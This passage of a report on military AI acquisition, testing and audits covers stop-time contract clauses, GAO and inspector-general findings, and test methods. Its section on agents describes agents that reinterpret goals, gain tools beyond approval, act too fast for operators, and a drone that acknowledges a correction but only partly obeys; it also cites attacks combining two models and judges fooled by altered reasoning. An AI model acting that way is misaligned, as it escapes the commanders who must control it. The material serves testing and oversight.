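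The clause omits the principle's phrase "unintended behavior" because a supplier and its customer could argue for months about what the designers intended, while logs can show whether a function stopped within three seconds of a command. The clause also covers a case that the principle may miss, in which a commander has to stop a system that is working properly. It defines a working link so that the supplier can't blame the radio for every late stop.

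But the drone could meet this clause and still stop too late, because the three seconds begin only when the operator sends the command. A better display from the supplier can help the operator notice a fault sooner and needs its own requirement, but the force has to train the operator.

A contract can also be stricter than current policy. The lost-link row would give this drone a stronger safeguard than the lost-communications rule that the department removed from Directive 3000.09 in 2023.

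### The American pathway, toolkit and guidelines

The US defence department has three main aids for this kind of work. The oldest is the Responsible AI guidelines, published in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the department. The guidelines include worksheets for planning, development and deployment, with questions such as whether a team has defined its task and performance measures, and who can return the system to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

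GAO reports that the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 *Pathway* aimed to develop the tools, processes and resources needed to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. They are tasks for the department's own offices, so they place no duty on suppliers.

The plan produced an online toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023. It drew partly on the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023). DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes the aim as translating ethical principles "into concrete benchmarks for each use case". In a presentation, Johnson (2025), the department's chief of Responsible AI, explained that users can filter the questions by role and project stage, then follow links to tools that address the risks they find. A version for rapid deployment has only the most essential questions.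 Johnson also listed a mapping to other standards, including MIL-STD-882E, which would help a team connect its answers to its safety analysis. But the toolkit can't choose the threshold for a particular drone, and a completed assessment binds the supplier only if the buyer puts the results in the contract.

The *Pathway* was still in use at the start of 2026, when GAO found that the department's guidance still assigned Responsible AI duties under it. The toolkit's status is less certain. In September 2025, CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still offered it, along with a separate toolkit for generative AI. CDAO officials later told GAO that they planned to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools across the department, which suggests that they had not abandoned them. It is unclear whether CDAO has revised the toolkit to fit the January 2026 strategy, or whether teams still use the Defense Innovation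 Unit's worksheets separately. Buyers may also struggle to get help, because the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### British, Japanese and Indian approaches

The British directive, JSP 936, says more about suppliers than the American principles do. The MOD wants the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. Its teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product good enough for its intended use. If a model affects safety, the supplier needs suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument. A supplier that builds on open-source or other third-party software must also explain convincingly why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin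 of all training and test data must be documented, whoever supplied it.

The MOD also recommends that every requirement include a way to demonstrate it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance. This is close to the method in the drone example, but the wording is "should", so a team can leave it out. The directive also says only that contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms throughout a system's life, with clear ownership of the data, algorithms, models and tests. A firmer rule would make sense, because a buyer who forgets to secure these rights may have to pay heavily for them later. Teams should also check whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from modifying or operating what it has bought. The British rules were still being put into practice in October 2025, when the UK MOD (2025) described its work with senior officers for responsible AI as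 "the start of a journey".

Japan's Ministry of Defense published a guideline on AI in defence equipment in June 2025. It applies to research and development, so officials examine a project well before buying the finished product. They first classify the equipment as high or low risk, according to how much the AI influences its destructive effect. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical review of matters such as human responsibility, reliability and safety. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, however well a design performs in tests.

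India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024, developed with the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It offers criteria to developers and evaluators. Deactivation is not one of the five headings, so an Indian buyer who wanted a three-second stop would do best to specify it separately.

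The three approaches therefore affect a company at different points. The Japanese reviews can end a project early, and the Indian criteria help evaluators judge a system. The British directive gives the most direct instructions on what to demand from a supplier. In all three countries, a buyer still has to set the figures for each system.

### The review of 13 federal acquisitions

US federal purchases show what can happen when buyers skip these steps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, with 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four were in defence: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, the Army's Project Linchpin for building and testing models, and a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle. The sample is too small and selective to represent all federal buying, but officials at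 these agencies and the Department of Commerce described the same six difficulties, which concerned expertise, data rights, slow purchasing, requirements, testing and price.

The defence department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. But the lack of requirements made a fast schedule harder to enforce, because officials could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries on which fast software development depends. Officials have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

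Two projects at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show why agencies should secure data and testing rights in the first contract. One team bought a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images but did not obtain certain data rights, so it couldn't share the results with other federal and state agencies. Another team used an existing contract to meet its deadlines and then could not require the supplier to carry out tests after the award. Project Maven's managers held a two-day meeting on data rights with legal, programme and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards.

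Buyers also need people who can judge whether a threshold is good. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that limited technical expertise made it hard to set criteria for choosing a supplier. Federal standards officials added that no universal tests exist for AI because the products vary so much. Under the budget office's general guidance on buying AI, memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, agencies that evaluate a model independently should use data that resembles what the model will handle in service and that the supplier can't access. A supplier with access to the data could train its model to pass the test.

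Price was a problem even when the requirement was clear. One proposal for the XM-30 priced an AI licence at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected it and began looking for cheaper terms. Project Linchpin staff said buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure it will need for years afterwards.

GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and put them in a shared government repository. None had such a rule, and all four agreed to adopt one. This would cost little and spare buyers some avoidable mistakes, but its effect would be modest because a model clause doesn't help buyers who are free to ignore it or who lack the expertise to fill in the numbers.

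### Buying software faster

Since 2020 the US defence department has had a separate route for buying software, the software acquisition pathway, now its main one. After a planning phase, a team works with users through short cycles of coding, testing and release, instead of delivering a fixed list of requirements years later. This suits AI models, which suppliers update often. But every release has to meet clauses such as the three-second stop, even as other features change.

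Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the pathway on two invented programmes. One was an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator, and the other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The researchers followed both through the planning phase and judged whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support on five concerns. They listed 20 relevant documents, including the *Pathway* and the toolkit. For the targeting system they found:

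| Concern | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary guidance, which a team may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content on the origin, labelling quality or versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No standard trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
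| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review to confirm that operators can override the system |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI. The last row matters most for the "Governable" principle. A programme could finish planning and begin development without anyone checking that its design lets an operator step in. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, with compulsory content on training data and on when to retrain a model or return to an older one.

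The ratings are one analyst's informed judgements about documents, not measurements of real programmes. A capable team could fill every gap itself, but an inexperienced one probably could not, and the April review suggests that expertise is scarce.

New rules on using AI to write software took effect on 8 September 2026, three months after that paper. They could apply to the code for a drone's stop function. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code and must treat it as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records provide some of the traceability that Lugo and Davis found lacking, though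 recording the tools used to write a program is different from recording the data used to develop the model inside it.

The instruction also affects contracts. For approved AI tools that handle the department's own code, officials want contractual guarantees that the supplier won't use government data or prompts to train outside models. The department's components must also verify that any AI capability meets performance benchmarks before deploying it, and monitor it afterwards. Each component works out the requirements for its own uses, so the instruction requires benchmarks but doesn't specify the figures.

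The January 2026 strategy added a much tighter deadline by calling for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and it made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the requirements that cause this delay, but it deals with obstacles one at a time. A buyer with 30 days could still repeat the drone's 20 hours of stop trials. The greater danger is that the buyer treats the retest as another obstacle and asks for a waiver.

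The board cannot waive requirements set by statute. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, argues that the services also need to agree on what evidence is good enough. At present each sets its own sample sizes and statistical methods. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy would not have to look at the evidence before testing the model for ship turbines. A shared standard would let the Navy reuse some of that work, but the Navy would still need to run trials on turbines, because the Air Force's results apply to a different defined use.

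## Testing before and after fielding

If a contract requires 299 stop trials, someone has to run them, check whether the results hold with real operators and an opponent, and repeat them when the model changes. In the United States, contractors and government engineers first do developmental testing, which checks whether the design works. Government testers then do operational testing, which checks whether the finished system works in realistic conditions.

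### One drone, stage by stage

The table shows what testers can learn about each property at each stage, using the armed patrol drone with the three-second stop clause as an example. The drone's model picks out vehicles in camera images, and an operator decides whether to attack.

| Stage | Reliability | Unintended bias | Human safety | Disengagement and deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests on images kept out of training | Missed vehicles and false alarms | Error rates by region, if the images are labelled by region | Only how often the model mistakes civilian vehicles for targets | Nothing, because a model alone has no switch |
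| Integration tests | Whether answers change on the drone's own camera and computer | Whether the new camera widens a gap between groups | Whether the weapon lock and flight limits work with the model | Whether a command reaches every function |
| Developmental testing | Performance in the planned conditions | Only for the vehicles and places on the test range | The response to deliberate faults | Success rate and time from command to stop |
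| Operational testing | Performance of drone and crew together, under attack | Little, because few civilians are present | How often operators catch wrong targets, but not the rate of very rare accidents | Whether operators notice a fault and act in time |
| After fielding | Unusual inputs and confirmed errors, but not errors nobody discovers | Errors among the real population, though overlooked civilians may leave no record | Accidents and near misses | Results of drills and real stops |

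For testing before fielding, the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves. It must contain no items from the other three and must include unfamiliar conditions.

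Secrecy matters because developers can overfit to a test without cheating. Suppose they train 20 versions of the model, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and score them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 96.3% on average, by luck alone. The developers would choose that version, and they would need fresh images to discover that it is no better than the rest. The ban on shared items also leaves a loophole, because two video frames a fraction of a second apart count as different items. Testers should therefore hold back whole flights or places.

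A model that tested well on its own can perform worse once it is integrated into the drone. The drone's computer is probably smaller than the developer's, so engineers may compress the model to fit, and a compressed model can give different answers. The manual tells testers to consider this effect. They must also examine how the model interacts with the other components and the operator.

Developmental testers then try the whole drone across its planned conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and that rapid changes to a system make it even harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, so that they can reject requirements that no practical test could verify, and using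 formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. Engineers might prove that no restart sequence turns the drone's weapon release back on, but they could not prove in the same way that the model recognises every bus.

In operational testing, ordinary crews fly the drone while another team plays the enemy. The manual requires testers to assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and respond to it. Survivability tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its data or altering objects to fool it. The Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate the system against all five AI principles, but refers them to the Responsible AI toolkit for details, and the toolkit sets no pass marks.

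An official, not the testers, decides whether to field a system, weighing the test findings against military need, cost and schedule. An autonomous weapon may also need the senior review described earlier. The official can limit the approval to what the tests support. For example, if the drone did well by day and badly at night, the official could approve it for daytime patrols only.

### Monitoring and updates

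The manual requires testing to continue after a system enters service. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests. Test organisations must support monitoring, such as automatic alerts or disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version. They must also make it possible to detect data drift (a change in the inputs) promptly.

A drift monitor can detect that this month's images contain far more snow than the training images, but it cannot determine whether the model has misidentified the vehicles in them. To find that out, someone has to check a sample of the model's identifications against another source, such as a ground patrol.

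An update can also raise the average score while introducing new dangers. Suppose the old model makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and the new one makes 150, so accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5%. If 60 of the 150 errors are on images the old model got right, the update has fixed 110 errors and created 60. Operators who learned the old model's weak points won't expect the new ones. Testers should therefore compare the two versions image by image and check whether the new errors are concentrated in one region or type of vehicle.

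### What the American rules cover

These rules best suit models like the drone's detector. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. The December 2024 version does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Department of Defense planned to add both once test procedures matured. The guidebook also leaves testing of generative AI to later editions, so neither document gives a full procedure for testing the language models that the department now wants within 30 days of release.

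The manual sets duties, whereas test guidance is generally optional, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. Yet the department tells readers on an undated web page to use the guidebook because formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is "not yet available". A programme manager could therefore skip much of the advice on the early stages, when faults are cheapest to fix.

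### Assurance under JSP 936

The MOD applies the British directive to every defence project that includes AI, so the directive has no exemption like the American one for a language model that drafts plans. The MOD keeps no list of acceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does its work, not on what the system does. A British team testing the patrol drone would use the results as evidence in its safety case, for example to support a claim that operators can stop the drone in time.

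A British development team would have more influence over the evidence than an American one, because the American manual requires testers to withhold data from developers, whereas in Britain an independent check is only recommended.

The MOD also told its organisations to adapt their existing assurance processes instead of creating duplicates. When the directive came out in November 2024, the supporting tools were still unfinished. They included a template for describing models, sets of assurance questions and a collection of case studies. Officials planned to try the tools on live projects before writing the full guidance. The MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

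### The cuts to the operational test office

The American manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run the tests, but this office approves their test plans for major weapons and judges whether the testing was adequate. It can also approve exceptions to the manual for the systems it oversees. Less than six months after the manual took effect, Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half.

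The office had 94 staff before the cuts, 82 of them civilians and 12 military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, a reduction of 52% overall and 63% among civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher figure of nearly 100 civilian posts. That figure may include civilians on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth sent back.

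Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That would be almost $6 million for each of 52 civilian posts, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, presumably the support contractors. Hegseth ended their work within seven days, though the office could ask to restore some of it after 60 days.

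A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. The cut from 94 staff to 45 raised the load from fewer than two programmes per person to almost four. Some officers had to cover types of weapon they did not know well. Stopping one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The remaining officers told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented operational shortcomings.

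The department can fairly reply that the services still test their weapons and that the office keeps its legal duties. GAO's warning also relies heavily on the judgement of staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. But undocumented faults are hard to count, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, had already called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

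Congress asked the office for its own account of the effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office had not delivered it by May 2026. GAO made no recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should extend the office's legal mandate to the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. Some officers feared that the services could use that route to avoid certain tests.

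The office still has to extend its manual to generative AI, but it now has far fewer people to do the work.

### Agents and the assumptions behind testing

The gap matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves and use tools such as databases and messaging systems. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much confidence existing test methods could justify for such systems.

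The researchers screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices, such as methods, metrics and procedures. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the thing under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. Against these practices they set seven properties of agents. An agent may:

- carry its memory over to the next session or operator
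- change its priorities without an instruction
- gain new tools and connections after approval
- take actions that nobody listed in advance
- choose which sources to consult
- vary more from run to run as a task gets longer, because each step builds on the last
- delegate work to other agents in ordinary language.

These properties weaken all eight of the assumptions that the researchers found.

| What testers assume | What an agent may do |
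|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a few cases from each | Invent actions that do not fit the classes |
| They know the inputs when they design the test | Find its own inputs while working |
| The list of connected systems is fixed | Connect to new ones in service |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Let an early difference change everything that follows |
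| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change as its memory grows, with the same software |
| The objective stays fixed | Reinterpret or reorder its goals |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Behave differently when another agent supplies its inputs |
| An operator can understand and stop the system in time | Act too fast, or in too many places, for one person to follow |

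The first assumption makes testing feasible, because nobody can try every case. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that recommends how to allocate military units. In one case it moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and in another it reassigns the unit protecting the main attack force an hour before that force is due to advance. A tester might put these in one class because both are reassignments, and try only the maintenance move.

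If testers group recommendations by type of action, a commander who reads that the agent passed its tests on reassignments would have no evidence about the reassignment that could lose the battle. Testers could group recommendations by consequence instead. Engineers could also add a rule that blocks any order removing the main force's protection unless the commander approves it. Such rules are easier to test than the agent's judgement, but they cover only the dangers that someone anticipated.

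When the assumption that results stay valid fails, the failure is harder to notice. In another of the study's examples, an agent tracks ships and aircraft for a naval task group. Suppose that on Monday it infers that a radar contact is a fishing boat and stores the conclusion. On Tuesday a new officer comes on watch and sees "fishing boat", with no indication that the label was inferred without anyone looking at the vessel. The agent may then direct its sensors elsewhere because it treats the contact as identified.

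The agent's software has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts a retest, even though the agent now has a memory that the testers never examined. Clearing the memory at each watch would restore the tested condition but defeat the purpose of the system. The commander needs the display to separate observations from inferences and show the age of each. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and feeding it samples of the same live data. If the two systems' outputs begin to differ, accumulated memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour, though someone still has to work out which copy is right.

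The researchers set out ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. Three concern specifying the agent's behaviour, which would require testers to limit the agent to a stated role, judge its steps as well as its final answer, and check its most serious actions against rules before it takes them. Three concern stability, or whether testers can detect a change in behaviour, find the cause and correct it. The last four concern groups of agents. Testers would have to relate the group's performance to that of its members, observe the messages between them, trace errors to their source and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

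Some testing tools are immature. Testers often use a language model to judge an agent's record, but in one experiment the study cites, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testing each model separately is also not enough. In another experiment, two models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them.

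Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support a broad claim such as "this planning agent is reliable". They recommend giving test results an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They did not test any agents, and classified programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe. They also leave open how to show that a person can supervise an agent, the assumption the "Governable" principle most depends on.

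### Testing whether an agent understands orders

An agent that works from written or spoken orders can fail in a way that the drone's stop button cannot, because it can receive an order correctly and misunderstand it. In March 2026 Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed a test for this, called Interpretive Alignment Testing. Operators write typical orders and record what they mean by each. A second team then creates misleading circumstances, for example with false sensor reports or planted intelligence. Testers compare the agent's interpretation of each order with the recorded meaning and give the difference a value, d, from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (entirely different). For N orders,

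score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

The agency buying the system sets the minimum score for deployment.

An average is risky here because some orders matter more than others. Suppose a test has 100 orders, ten of which tell the agent to abort. The agent understands the other 90 perfectly but takes five of the abort orders to mean "pause, then resume", and testers assign each error a difference of 0.8. The differences add up to 4, or 0.04 per order, so the score is 0.96. The agent would pass a threshold of 0.95 despite misunderstanding half of the abort orders. Testers should therefore score abort orders separately and require much better results on them.

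A system can understand an order without obeying it, so Sahoo proposes a second measure, which divides the change in behaviour after a correction by the change the operator intended. In his example, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. Those levels may suit a change of search area, but not an order to abort, which has failed if one weapon in ten continues.

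Sahoo demonstrates the proposal only with an invented mission of eight drones and made-up scores, not with a real agent, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied it since. Assigning a value to d may be the hardest part, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two meanings. For abort orders, testers could avoid this problem by recording whether the agent stopped instead of relying on what it says it understood.

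### The audit of test policy and the cost of delay

Testing usually gets attention when it delays a weapon. In December 2025 GAO reported that the department expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. The auditors compared American test policies with four practices of leading companies:

- involving testers when planning the purchase
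- testing in repeated short cycles
- using digital twins, which are computer models of a particular product, and linked design data
- collecting users' comments throughout.

The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely left them out. In nearly half of the eight programmes GAO also looked at, officials had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. This can be slow to correct. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

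The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was that the Navy require formal agreements on user feedback, but the Navy considered its existing consultation sufficient. Defence officials also objected that GAO had blamed testing for delays, and the auditors clarified that the causes include technical problems that tests merely reveal late. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its main test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO. The audit covered weapons in general, but late access to data is especially harmful for AI, because testers need to know what data a model was trained on before they can choose examples it has not seen.

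The case for moving faster is that delay can also kill people. Suppose a new air defence aid would save two lives a month. Three more months of testing would then lead to six deaths that the aid would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that the aid has a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, and the tests would find the fault four times in five, testing would save eight lives on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of a fault is only 5%, testing would save four lives on average, so the delay is not worthwhile. But officials often can't estimate that chance well until they have done some of the testing.

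In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. Better facilities can produce the same evidence sooner, but reducing oversight is riskier because it saves time partly by leaving some questions unasked. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposes saving time another way, by adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems. A drone crash on an empty range costs money but kills no pilot, so testers could reasonably accept more crashes in return for faster results.

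A force can also put a system into limited service while testing continues. One unit might fly the patrol drone with its weapons locked and use only the camera. Ground patrols would check a sample of the vehicles it identified, including some it had classified as civilian. The unit could use the drone for scouting straight away, while testers collected evidence about local vehicles that they couldn't get at an American test range. This would not help with a missile interceptor, which is useless until it can fire.

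## What audits have found

Defence departments publish few test results for individual systems, so outsiders rely on auditors to learn whether project teams follow the principles. In the United States, the auditors are the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the department's inspector general. GAO has reviewed how the department buys AI and how it tests weapons. Its October 2026 report, which senators requested in 2024, is about the Responsible AI programme itself.

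### The survey of ten projects

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, auditors surveyed ten of the department's components about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The auditors' summaries of the projects were current as of March 2026.

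The survey covered fewer than 3% of the department's 378 known uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was probably higher.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten components had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Requirements | Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets |
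| Monitoring after fielding | Seven officials expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six officials said their offices had identified some; four said they had not |

The answers on requirements are a bad sign because suppliers have to deliver only what their contracts specify, and one of the six tenets in the 2021 memorandum is to write Responsible AI into formal requirements. But most of the tenets concern matters such as oversight and training, so a project could have a strict requirement for an off switch that nobody had connected to the tenets. A requirement that did match the tenets might also contain no figures.

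The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have had different reasons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring may also have been another office's job. However, the department's December 2024 manual already required testing to continue after deployment for most systems that learn from labelled examples. If any of the three projects fell under the manual, its team may not have heard of the rule.

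The six offices that had identified risks were not necessarily doing worse than the other four. Every targeting system has operational risks, and a good team finds them early. An office that has found none may have a harmless tool or may not have looked for risks.

The Marine Corps respondent wrote that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics, a problem that data rights in a contract are supposed to prevent.

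Czyz told NPR that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." A team that ignored them was therefore not breaking a departmental instruction.

### Limits of the survey

GAO warned that its results do not generalise to the whole department. The auditors chose the components rather than sampling at random, so a margin of error cannot be calculated. Even in a random sample, four projects out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

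The officials were also describing their own projects, which they had reason to present favourably, so their unfavourable answers are more credible than their favourable ones. An official gains little by admitting that no requirement matches the tenets. Favourable answers can also be vague, since "we have taken steps towards oversight" could refer to a working board or only to a paragraph in a draft.

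The survey closed almost five months before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy weakened anything. It is more useful as a baseline for a later survey.

The auditors asked mainly about requirements, oversight and plans. They did not measure how often the systems made mistakes, whether the errors affected one group more than others, or how quickly an operator could stop a system. A team could follow every recommendation and still build a detector that misses one vehicle in five.

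### The state of the Responsible AI programme

Other findings come from the department's records and interviews, so they do not depend on which ten projects the auditors chose. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three had been filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The department had 378 known uses of AI, or 126 for each of the three staff. The department's components do most of the work on individual projects, but they told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them.

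The office had also moved down the hierarchy. Its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

In April 2026, almost four years after the department issued the *Pathway*, CDAO records listed 29 of the *Pathway*'s 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The other 35 make up 55% of the total, but the tasks differ in difficulty. One of the first completed required each component to name or hire someone to lead its Responsible AI work, which is much easier than building a tool that tests a model.

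The department's Responsible AI Working Council, which has existed since May 2021 to help components solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk.

Officials from four components said that, during the gap, they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the *Pathway*, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while setting up its own oversight. The survey took place during the last months of the gap, so its results may reflect a low point for the programme. The council resumed meeting but still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Bot Mutiny quotes the auditors' warning that the council "is at risk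 of lapsing again".

### The recommendations and the department's reply

GAO recommended to the Secretary that the CDAO issue a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email.

By 22 October it had implemented neither, but the report was only eight days old and the auditors had set no deadline. A charter is short, and the CDAO could write one in a few weeks. Agreement on staffing means less, because CDAO officials had already said they did not expect to hire.

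The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an earlier finding that the department had not assigned anyone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and had no timetable for doing so. Until that work is done, the department will find it hard to say how many more AI specialists it needs.

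A recommendation can be closed without any change in practice. GAO accepted that the department had met an earlier recommendation on its AI strategies because the 2023 strategy and its guidance included the principles of an accountability framework. That was a reasonable test of a strategy document, but if auditors judge the new charter the same way, the department could satisfy them before the council has solved any problems.

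### The inspector general's 2024 evaluation

The programme's difficulties began before the change of administration in 2025. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) examined how the CDAO was developing AI strategy and policy. The Deputy Secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining the new office's powers. Two years after that deadline, both the directive and an instruction to put it into effect were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

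Four older organisations had merged to form the CDAO, and evaluators found more than 60 official documents that still named one of the four as owner. The two drafts would have replaced or cancelled only six of them. The CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. When responsibilities overlap, each office may assume that the other is checking a system.

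The inspector general recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy, and that it sort out the old documents and get the two new ones approved. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed. It produced guidance that satisfied the first recommendation. It also said it would issue the instruction, but the second recommendation remained open. GAO's 2026 report cites a chartering directive for the office, so the department has evidently issued that document since.

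The evaluators had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI products. They dropped that part because they considered the policy problems more urgent, and said they would consider a later evaluation. As a result, their work, like GAO's 2025 survey, does not measure how well any system performed.

### Britain and Australia

No comparable independent audit of the British or Australian defence principles appears to be public. The closest British document is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the annual statements that JSP 936 requires from senior officers for responsible AI. Seventeen organisations within the ministry had appointed such an officer.

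The ministry said its implementation was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a few reported that they were not yet using AI. All the statements listed a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge. The American auditors also found a staff shortage but did not rank it above the problems with coordination. Several organisations wanted more consistent contract terms.

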